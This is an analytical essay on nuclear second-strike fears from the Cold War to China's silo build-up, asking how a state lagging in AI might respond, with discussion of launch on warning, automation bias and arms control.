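The Soviet Union was vulnerable for some years. Its first long-range missiles were few and could not stay at high readiness, and their warheads were probably in storage, according to Podvig (2025). *Fluid Foundations* (Mendenhall 2018) notes that American missile submarines were completely safe from the Soviet navy in 1961. During that year's crisis over Berlin, White House aides worked out how a surprise attack might destroy the Soviet Union's few long-range weapons, but President Kennedy did not order one.

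In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles and how much he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. If the shortage was a large part of his motive, Soviet weakness helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, even though Khrushchev never chose preventive war.

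### The United States and China's bomb

One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how much planning followed. Kennedy's officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but Khrushchev rebuffed them. They then discussed commando raids with the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack.

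Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, opposed attacking China's nuclear facilities. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike back at American territory. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay China's nuclear program by only four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild the facilities underground and strengthen its air defences, and that it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

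Johnson also warned that intelligence was too poor to guarantee finding every target. Analysts expected China to use plutonium and suspected that a site at Baotou was making it. But the first bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, a plant Johnson thought might never be finished. Lanzhou had produced its first bomb-grade uranium by January 1964. If saboteurs had destroyed only Baotou that summer, China would probably still have been able to test its bomb.

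On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and he agreed. They were still willing to consider acting with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Burr and Richelson think the coming presidential election also influenced Johnson, who was campaigning as the peace candidate.

American leaders feared that a nuclear China would gain prestige and that India or Japan would want bombs too. They did not fear for their own second strike, so they had less reason to attack than a state expecting to lose its deterrent would have. The case still shows how hard it is to estimate whether a preventive attack would work, even when the targets are large factories.

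China had a few nuclear weapons by 1969, when its troops fought Soviet forces on their border. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. He may have been testing the idea or trying to frighten China. The Soviet Union did not attack, and border talks began in October.

### The American window of vulnerability

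In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat* (Lambeth, 1975) warned that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy America's Minuteman missiles in their silos and keep a large force in reserve. By the end of the decade, a common claim was that 210 of the 1,400 Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 per cent of the American silo force. In 1981 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* reported that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, expected five to seven dangerous years.

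*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) checked these fears against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who had kept missile test results. American intelligence believed that half the warheads of the newest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In tests, the distance was about 400 metres.

This difference matters a great deal against a silo. If *R* is the distance within which a warhead destroys the silo and *C* is the distance within which half the warheads land, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

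1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

Suppose *R* is 300 metres, an illustrative figure. If *C* is 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 per cent chance and two have an 86 per cent chance, so an attack with two warheads on each of 1,000 silos leaves about 140 intact. If *C* is 400 metres, two warheads have only a 54 per cent chance, and about 460 silos survive. (This assumes that every missile works and that the misses are independent.)

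Podvig calculated that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely had the ability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. Analysts had also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought the silos could withstand at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest could withstand 1,500, and about 40 per cent no more than 150.

Intelligence analysts probably misjudged Soviet motives too. They wrote that the Soviet Union aimed to fight and win a nuclear war, but Podvig found that it spent heavily on helping its missiles survive an attack and comparatively little on making them accurate. Soviet commanders made a similar mistake about the United States. Former officials told interviewers that the high command took American silos for first-strike weapons because they looked so poorly protected and stood so close together, according to the National Security Archive's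 *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

Even if US missile silos had been as vulnerable as Americans feared, US submarines and bombers could have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy. A Soviet leader would also have had to gamble on an attack that nobody had ever tried. In *Politically unthinkable*, Michaels (2024) argues that scenarios of nuclear use need to include the political difficulty of deciding to attack, as well as the technical details.

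The United States responded by developing the MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile and a missile defence programme. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, and recommended putting the new MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. The fear ended even though the silos were no safer, because officials had stopped judging the deterrent by its weakest part.

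### American submarines and the Soviet fear of "checkmate"

The Soviet case is the closest to that of a state lagging in AI, because the United States could find many of the Soviet Union's hidden weapons and had much better computers. The first modern Soviet missile submarines went to sea in 1968. They were noisy, and to reach the Atlantic they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy listened with hydrophones on the seabed. In *The Third Battle*, Owen Cote, a historian of submarine warfare, calls the years from about 1960 to 1980 a "happy time" for the Americans hunting Soviet submarines.

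In March 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* began following a Soviet submarine carrying 16 nuclear missiles near Norway. *Batfish* lost contact in a storm after 51 hours, and the navy needed about two days and a patrol aircraft to find the Soviet submarine again. *Batfish* then followed it for 44 days, including 19 when the Soviet submarine was on alert, often about 1,600 nautical miles from the American coast, according to the Submarine Force Museum. The United States could probably have sunk it on short notice during those weeks, but could not have counted on doing so during the two days after the storm.

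Following one submarine in peacetime is much easier than destroying a whole fleet of them at once. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* but expects critics to object to how often Long and Green use words like "likely" and "could have". Even with the documents they found, nobody can know how much of the Soviet force an attack would have destroyed.

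According to *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, the strategy depended on Soviet submarines staying noisy, their crews not knowing how often they were followed, and their patrols continuing in the open ocean. All three conditions weakened. John Walker, an American naval officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in late 1967 and helped its navy understand how well the Americans could hear its submarines. From the 1970s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in protected waters near home. Much quieter attack submarines followed in the 1980s.

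The Soviet Union reduced the danger within a few years by changing where its submarines patrolled, but it took about fifteen years to build much quieter submarines.

The United States was already making its missiles more accurate when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield, in 1983. *Red Glare* (Long 2018) reports Soviet calculations that by the mid-1990s a retaliatory strike might hit only 100 American targets. A modestly effective shield could halve that number, and a very good one could cut it to fewer than ten.

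The threat of 100 nuclear explosions would still have been a powerful deterrent, but it did not reassure Soviet leaders. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and later led the country, concluded in 1981 that the United States did not want to start a war. He feared that it wanted enough superiority to coerce the Soviet Union and declare "checkmate" without one.

Soviet leaders also knew they were behind in computing. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that small children in the United States played with computers, while his defence ministry did not have one in every office. Western export controls made it harder to catch up. *Variable MADness* points out that the usual theory of stable deterrence depends not only on nuclear weapons but also on each superpower being able to stop the other from gaining a lasting advantage. A Soviet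 leader in 1983 had reason to doubt that his country could keep stopping the United States from gaining one.

Andropov also had about twelve years before the mid-1990s, and his existing forces could devastate the United States in the meantime. In theory, this was the time for a preventive attack, but according to Long, the Soviet Union instead considered attacking the shield's satellites, building decoys, and building underwater missiles that a space-based shield could not stop. A preventive attack would have brought the nuclear retaliation that Soviet leaders were trying to avoid. Leonid Brezhnev, Andropov's predecessor, had taken part in a 1972 exercise that began with an American first strike. One general remembered him trembling when he had to press a button and asking the defence minister whether it was really only an exercise.

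The Soviet Union also negotiated. Fear of American technology had already encouraged it to accept the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the START I treaty of 1991, which reduced long-range nuclear weapons, reflected the American idea of a stable balance and helped put Moscow at a disadvantage. If so, a declining nuclear power chose to sign a treaty that favoured its rival rather than fight.

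Scholars still disagree about why the Soviet Union accepted its decline. Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, asks how much the end of the Cold War was due to power and how much to ideology. If the Soviet response depended largely on the beliefs of Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, another leader might have taken more risks.

It is also unclear how much the American advantage mattered. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, disputes the theory that secure nuclear forces make further competition pointless. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, he started by asking why both superpowers kept racing in the 1970s if more weapons could not help them. The Arms Control Association's critical review, also titled *The Revolution That Failed*, replies that the nuclear balance had almost no effect on the Vietnam peace talks, the 1973 Middle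 East war or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Andropov's "checkmate" may therefore have been a less realistic danger than he thought.

### RYAN and Able Archer

Soviet leaders also feared an attack that might come within days. In 1981 Andropov announced a programme called RYAN, after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. KGB officers abroad counted lit windows in government buildings at night and watched for unusual blood donation drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them.

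RYAN included a computer model that measured long-term decline. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a 1990 report, which the government released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. Soviet officials considered 60 acceptable and anything below 40 dangerous. In 1984 the score was 45.

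A score like this can't show whether an attack is imminent, because the United States could grow stronger for years without planning a war. But by using the score in a warning programme, the KGB encouraged leaders to treat slow decline as a sign of immediate danger.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet military readied some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the preparations and advised against raising the alert level in response.

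The advisory board thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the danger was much smaller, and that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack. Even on the more alarming account, they were preparing for a strike they thought NATO might be about to launch. Their motive would have been to pre-empt that strike or prepare to retaliate, and it passed when the exercise ended, though their fear of American technology remained.

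The slower fear could still have made the alarm worse. Leaders who believed that the United States wanted a first-strike ability were more likely to misread an exercise. They would also soon have less time to check, because new American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, a few minutes' flight from Soviet targets.

Two months before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be an error. Within two years the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that Perimeter, once switched on, used sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found one and could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.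 This could reduce the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning, since retaliation no longer depended on the leaders surviving, but it also created a new way for a technical failure to contribute to a nuclear war.

### Japan in 1941 and strikes on states without nuclear weapons

Japan's leaders expected to weaken and chose war. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil in response to its expansion in Asia. Japan had imported most of its oil from America. It had stocks for about two years, and its navy was burning some 400 tonnes an hour. The American fleet was also growing fast. Japan's navy was about 70 per cent as strong as America's in 1941, but its planners expected that to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944.

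The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, but Japan's leaders refused. They doubted they could win a long war, but thought their chances would get worse if they waited. In December 1941 they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while they seized the oil fields of South-East Asia.

Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 shows that a great power that sees its decline as certain may start a war it will probably lose. But Japan could hope to capture the oil it lacked, whereas a state that bombed its rival's data centres would gain no chips. It would also risk being destroyed by nuclear retaliation within an hour, a risk Japan did not face in 1941.

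Since 1945, preventive strikes on nuclear programmes have hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so these cases show that nuclear powers will use force to prevent a future danger when the target can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. After the Osirak raid, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme in secret, much as Robert Johnson had expected China to do.

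### How much can six cases show?

Six cases without a preventive attack on a nuclear rival are weak evidence that the risk is small. If each case had an 11 per cent chance of ending in such an attack, there would still be about a 50 per cent chance of seeing none. At 39 per cent each, the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. The cases are also not independent, since the United States or the Soviet Union was the state that feared becoming vulnerable in all of them.

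The surviving record would look peaceful even if the risk had been high, because a large nuclear war caused by one of these fears might have left few historians to study it. American archives are also far more open than Russian or Chinese ones, and leaders may not have written down their most dangerous thoughts.

Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, writes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want general lessons. Context matters a great deal here because Eisenhower had a large nuclear advantage, Kennedy was worried about a country with no nuclear weapons, and the United States still had its submarines in the late 1970s.

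None of these governments expected a rival to be able to destroy its entire nuclear force. Soviet planners came closest to expecting this, but they still thought they could hit about 100 targets if the United States had no missile shield. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, a few years before its leaders would have learned whether the forecast was right.

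## What do states do instead when they doubt their future deterrent?

In the 1980s Soviet leaders considered decoys, anti-satellite weapons and unusual missiles, and also negotiated. A state that fears falling behind in AI has much the same choices. Pimpale groups them into building more weapons and keeping them on higher alert, trying to close the gap in AI, and seeking a treaty.

Pimpale expects more silos, submarines and mobile launchers to work for a while, because the attacker has to expand its own forces until it is sure of destroying the new ones too. In the long run, the lagging state could still lose if adding these forces costs it more than destroying them costs the attacker. To close the AI gap, it could disrupt the rival's supply chain, slip corrupted examples into the rival's training data, or sabotage the training itself. He thinks direct attacks on data centres or researchers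 would probably start a war.

Some of these responses make the deterrent safer but a crisis more dangerous.

| Response | How it protects the deterrent | Main weakness | Likely effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | The attacker has to destroy more | The rival may be able to match them cheaply | Could calm leaders, if the weapons can survive an attack |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | A false alarm could start a war | Leaves minutes to decide |
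| Delegated or automated launch | Killing the leaders doesn't prevent retaliation | Leaders give up some control | Officers or machines may act on very little information |
| Unusual delivery systems | They get around missile defences | They may be slow or hard to recall | The rival may not know what it is facing |
| Weapons against satellites | The rival loses sight of launchers | Large networks survive many losses | Blinding satellites can look like the start of an attack |
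| Covert sabotage | It slows the rival's AI | It has to come early | The rival may blame the state for ordinary faults |
| Arms control | It limits what the rival can build | The leading state may refuse | Could give both sides more time |

### China's new silos

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States. China now has about 620. Since 2020 it has built some 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields, and it is building 30 more elsewhere for an older liquid-fuel type. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States and estimates that over 300 of them may have missiles assigned.

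The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China had 620 in January 2026, so it would have to add about 95 a year for four years, twice its average since 2019. Production slowed in 2024, according to the Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Since 2023, the Pentagon has also not repeated its earlier forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035.

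American agencies have overestimated the growth of China's arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. But Kristensen and colleagues consider the current forecast feasible, and China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads.

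It is also unclear how many of the new silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images from several companies and found no sign of widespread loading, although crews could have loaded missiles between images. The researchers can account for 620 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly.

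Silos are a strange choice for a country worried about survivability. CSIS calculated that an American attack would destroy nearly all of China's. Aiming two warheads at each of 350 silos would use 700, nearly a fifth of the American stockpile. But the silos are useful for retaliation mainly if China can launch their missiles before the attack lands.

China appears to be working on the ability to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. The Pentagon thinks it probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, while CSIS counted three. According to the Pentagon's latest report, cited in Erickson (2025), China's system takes 90 seconds to detect a long-range missile and three to four minutes to raise the alert. An American land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so Chinese leaders would have about 26 minutes to decide, send the order and launch. They would have about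 six minutes if the missile came from a nearby submarine and the system detected it as quickly.

Chinese crews have rehearsed firing under this kind of pressure. In a November 2021 exercise, the organisers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The normal drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. Reports didn't specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles.

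Kristensen and colleagues don't regard any of this as proof that China has adopted launch on warning. It might want to arm and scatter its forces quickly in a crisis. China still keeps nearly all its warheads away from the launchers, and President Xi Jinping has dismissed several leaders of the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles. The researchers doubt he would hand warheads to the military under normal circumstances.

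### What Chinese strategists fear

Zhang uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China's leaders have always sized their nuclear force against whichever country they considered their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, its leaders judged the force sufficient and stopped expanding it, even though it could do very little to the United States, which was then almost an ally.

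After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. On Zhang's account, they worried most about whether the force could survive American counterforce weapons and missile defences. They settled the force's scale years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so fear of modern AI can't have started the build-up. China is an example of a state reacting to doubts about its second strike, but not yet to a rival's lead in AI.

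AI has since become part of the worry. After the United States used its Maven system in the 2026 war with Iran, theorists at China's National University of Defense Technology wrote about AI that merges intelligence, ranks targets, plans routes and helps carry out attacks. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that they see AI at work throughout the process of finding and striking a target. Before the war, researchers at the engineering university of the Rocket Force, which has to hide China's missiles, were already studying how to hunt such targets. They described a similar system that would combine drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals.

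CSIS also found growing concern among Chinese strategists that American conventional weapons could threaten China's nuclear forces. In June 2025, days after American bombs hit Iran's underground nuclear sites, Chinese state television interviewed Qian Qihu, a professor at an army engineering university. The programme said his team had developed a system to protect China's underground nuclear facilities from such bombs, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Promotes Iranian Coverage and Showcases Advanced Weapon Systems*. This is poor evidence that the system works, but it suggests that Chinese officials saw the attack on Iran as relevant to their own bunkers.

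Yet the fear doesn't seem to have made China's leaders despair. The Center for Global Security Research's *2025 Net Assessment Workshop Summary* (2026) reports a judgement that leaders in Moscow and Beijing generally think the nuclear balance is shifting in their favour. The participants attributed this to both countries' progress in adapting their forces to American precision weapons and missile defences. This is an American judgement about what foreign leaders think, so it may be wrong. If it is right, building more weapons has weakened the motive for a preventive attack, because leaders who expect to grow stronger have good reason to wait.

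### Fear, status or coercion?

Many people in Washington don't believe that fear explains China's build-up. Some American officials and analysts think China wants parity with the United States, a force that can coerce its neighbours, or the ability to fight a limited nuclear war. Others attribute the build-up to a desire for great-power status that has little to do with military calculations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described international experts as divided over whether China was responding to new American weapons or pursuing a revisionist agenda.

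The size of the arsenal can't settle this. Suppose China only wants to be sure that 30 warheads would reach their targets after an American first strike. The number it needs is

30 ÷ (share that survives the strike × share that gets past missile defences)

| Share that survives | Share that gets past defences | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 300 |
| 10% | 50% | 600 |
| 5% | 50% | 1,200 |

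These percentages are invented, chosen to give totals close to China's arsenal in 2019, today and as forecast for 2030. Under these assumptions, a government that wanted only a secure second strike could still quadruple its arsenal. The last row also shows why a lead in AI could feed an arms race. If better tracking cut the share of the arsenal that would survive from 10 to 5 per cent, the required arsenal would double.

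The new silos lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, where a government worried about precision strikes would want them. Parity seems an unlikely goal, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. A force meant mainly for coercion would probably keep more of its warheads ready to fire.

Fear of losing a second strike explains China's shorter-range weapons less well. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with significant uncertainty, that China has roughly 100 warheads for missiles that threaten its region. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking some with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. China doesn't need these weapons to destroy American cities in retaliation. It might want them to answer a small American nuclear attack in kind, but they would also be useful for threatening Taiwan or Japan.

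Fear for survivability is probably the main motive, but not the only one. Motives can also change, since a government that builds a secure force out of fear may later find that it can take more risks against its neighbours. Zhang expects the final size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds. If China kept expanding its arsenal after its second strike was clearly safe, which it did not do in the 1980s, the other explanations would look much stronger.

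### Russia's guarded waters and nuclear torpedo

Russia keeps most of its missile submarines in protected waters near home and is also developing Poseidon, a very large, uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo. In theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years, and no interceptor in orbit could stop it because it travels under water. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that people dispute whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment. President Putin announced a successful test in October 2025.

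Such a weapon could make retaliation more certain. Having a weapon at sea that never needed to change crews might reassure a state with few submarines. But sending messages under water is difficult, so the weapon would be hard to recall, and nobody would be aboard to question a mistaken order. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, an option the United States rejected for its new B-21.

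Russia may also be looking for a cheaper way to attack satellites. American officials said in 2024 that it was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Russia denied. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many small satellites that would be too expensive to shoot down one at a time, which would reverse the cost-exchange ratio. It would also endanger Russian and Chinese satellites, including those that warn of missile attacks.

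### Why a doubtful second strike invites automation

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that states with little confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its leaders and missiles within minutes might accept a less reliable system because it is faster, while a state that is sure it can retaliate would gain little from it. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States.

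Early warning is an obvious place to use AI, because software could recognise a missile launch faster than people can. But no nuclear attack has happened on the scale that the software would have to recognise, so developers would have to train it on simulated attacks. Enemies might also hack or deceive it.

Keeping a person in charge only partly solves this. Horowitz cites research by Linda Skitka and colleagues, who gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Horowitz calls this overreliance *automation bias*. Stanislav Petrov decided in 1983 that his warning system was wrong, but an officer who had spent years with a system that was nearly always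 right might believe a false alarm.

Horowitz also gives reasons why the danger may be smaller. Generals want weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Faster detection could give leaders more time to think. He accepts that the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, so his argument is an untested prediction.

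Dictators may be more willing to take the risk, he adds, because they distrust their own soldiers and want fewer people between themselves and the weapons. Xi's purge of the Rocket Force is consistent with that distrust. But he seems to have responded to unreliable officers by keeping the warheads in storage, which is slower and much safer than automation.

### When belief runs ahead of the technology

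Horowitz says people's trust in a new technology often goes through three periods. At first they overrate it, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. After some disappointments they underrate it, even though it keeps improving. He calls this a trust gap, and his example is the Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. With enough experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

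Horowitz writes mainly about users misjudging a system, but a rival's planners can misjudge it too. Suppose a navy's software can track each of five submarines 70 per cent of the time, while everybody believes the figure is 95 per cent. If the chances are independent, the navy's leaders will think they have a 77 per cent chance of tracking all five at once, but the real chance is 17 per cent. The lagging state's planners may also believe the 77 per cent figure and put their missiles on launch on warning. That could make the lagging state a more dangerous rival because of a capability the leading state never had.

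If a state misjudges the software, the effects could last long after it changes its mind, which can happen within a few months. Silos last for decades, and crews who have trained for years to fire within minutes won't quickly return to a slower routine.

Too little trust in the software would cause the opposite problem. If the software improved to 95 per cent after several embarrassing failures, the lagging state might still doubt it and stop building decoys just when it needed them. But the leading state's commanders might doubt it too, which would make them less likely to use it for an attack.

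### From a slow fear to a fast crisis

States may build more weapons and adopt launch on warning long before anyone finishes the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes. These steps are not attacks, but they become dangerous in a later crisis, which may have nothing to do with AI.

The hypothetical state with four missile submarines and sixty mobile launchers could come close to nuclear war in small steps, without anyone choosing a preventive war. Three years after its advisers' forecast, it has built silos, put them on launch on warning, and given some commanders permission to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Three years after that, it quarrels with its rival over an island, and a satellite gives a false warning of a missile launch.

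The old fear can also change how leaders interpret the alarm. Suppose the warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. (These numbers are invented.)

| When the alarm sounds | Leaders' estimate, before the alarm, that an attack will come that day | Chance they should then give that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
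| A crisis, with a rival they think could not disarm them | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| The same crisis, with a rival they think could disarm them | 1 in 100 | 91% |

The sensors are equally good in all three rows. In the last row, years of worry about the rival's AI have made the leaders more willing to believe the rival would strike, so an alarm almost convinces them of an attack when it should leave them unsure.

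With 26 minutes, leaders might catch a false alarm by checking the satellite report against a radar or telephoning the rival, but with six they might have to decide on the satellite report alone. A state that trusted its submarines to survive could avoid this choice by waiting to see whether anything exploded.

A conventional war would create more chances for error. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American attack on DF-26 launchers could look like the start of a disarming first strike. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit their nuclear forces. AI could also speed up the fighting. Horowitz warns that leaders who fear losing a war before they can make a considered decision may turn to launch on warning or let their commanders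 fire without further orders.

Building more weapons doesn't have to lead to this. Kristensen and colleagues think a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about survivability and so less likely to overreact. They also point out that the United States and Russia both insist their own ability to launch before an attack lands is stabilising. So far neither has fired on a false alarm. But a lagging state would be safer spending its money on launchers that can survive an attack than on missiles that must be launched within minutes.

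### What the leading state could do

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy for the United States, AGI Rideout, that puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, but it would not try to slow AI down. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

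Rideout would make an attack on American data centres less attractive by reducing what it could achieve. It would do less to ease a lagging state's fear of exposure. Some of the countermeasures might make that fear worse, since a defence against a rival's new missiles could also stop the missiles that rival needs for retaliation.

Mazarr pays more attention to the rival's fears. Under his plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also show restraint in using its new abilities, improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, avoid falling far behind and make its society more resilient. He objects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate, not on a constant threat to strike first. He admits that there is too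 little trust for promises alone to be enough.

CSIS suggests that the United States could protect its missile silos with interceptors that cover only a small area and build better shelters for its bombers. Both would make American forces safer without stopping Chinese missiles aimed at cities, so China would have less reason to respond with more warheads.

Small agreements might also reduce the chance of an accident. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests building on this with wider commitments to human control over launch decisions and an agreement to share information about accidents involving autonomous military systems. He concedes that states with an insecure second strike are the most likely to want automatic launch and so may be the least willing to give it up.

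Pimpale doubts that a treaty would work, even though it could in principle limit satellites, interceptors and the compute used for military research. He argues that arms control has succeeded only when both sides bore similar burdens, and that a leading state has no incentive to sign if only the lagging state benefits. He probably underestimates what the leading state would gain. It might accept some limits to keep its rival from moving to launch on warning, which would endanger its cities, or from sabotaging its data centres.

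The lagging state may not want to sign an arms control agreement either. CSIS expects China to remain reluctant until its forces are closer to America's in quality as well as number. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired, so the old treaties offer little to build on. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and one proposal is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

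Inspectors could check limits on satellites and interceptors much more easily than limits on sonar software, which a navy could improve the day after they left.
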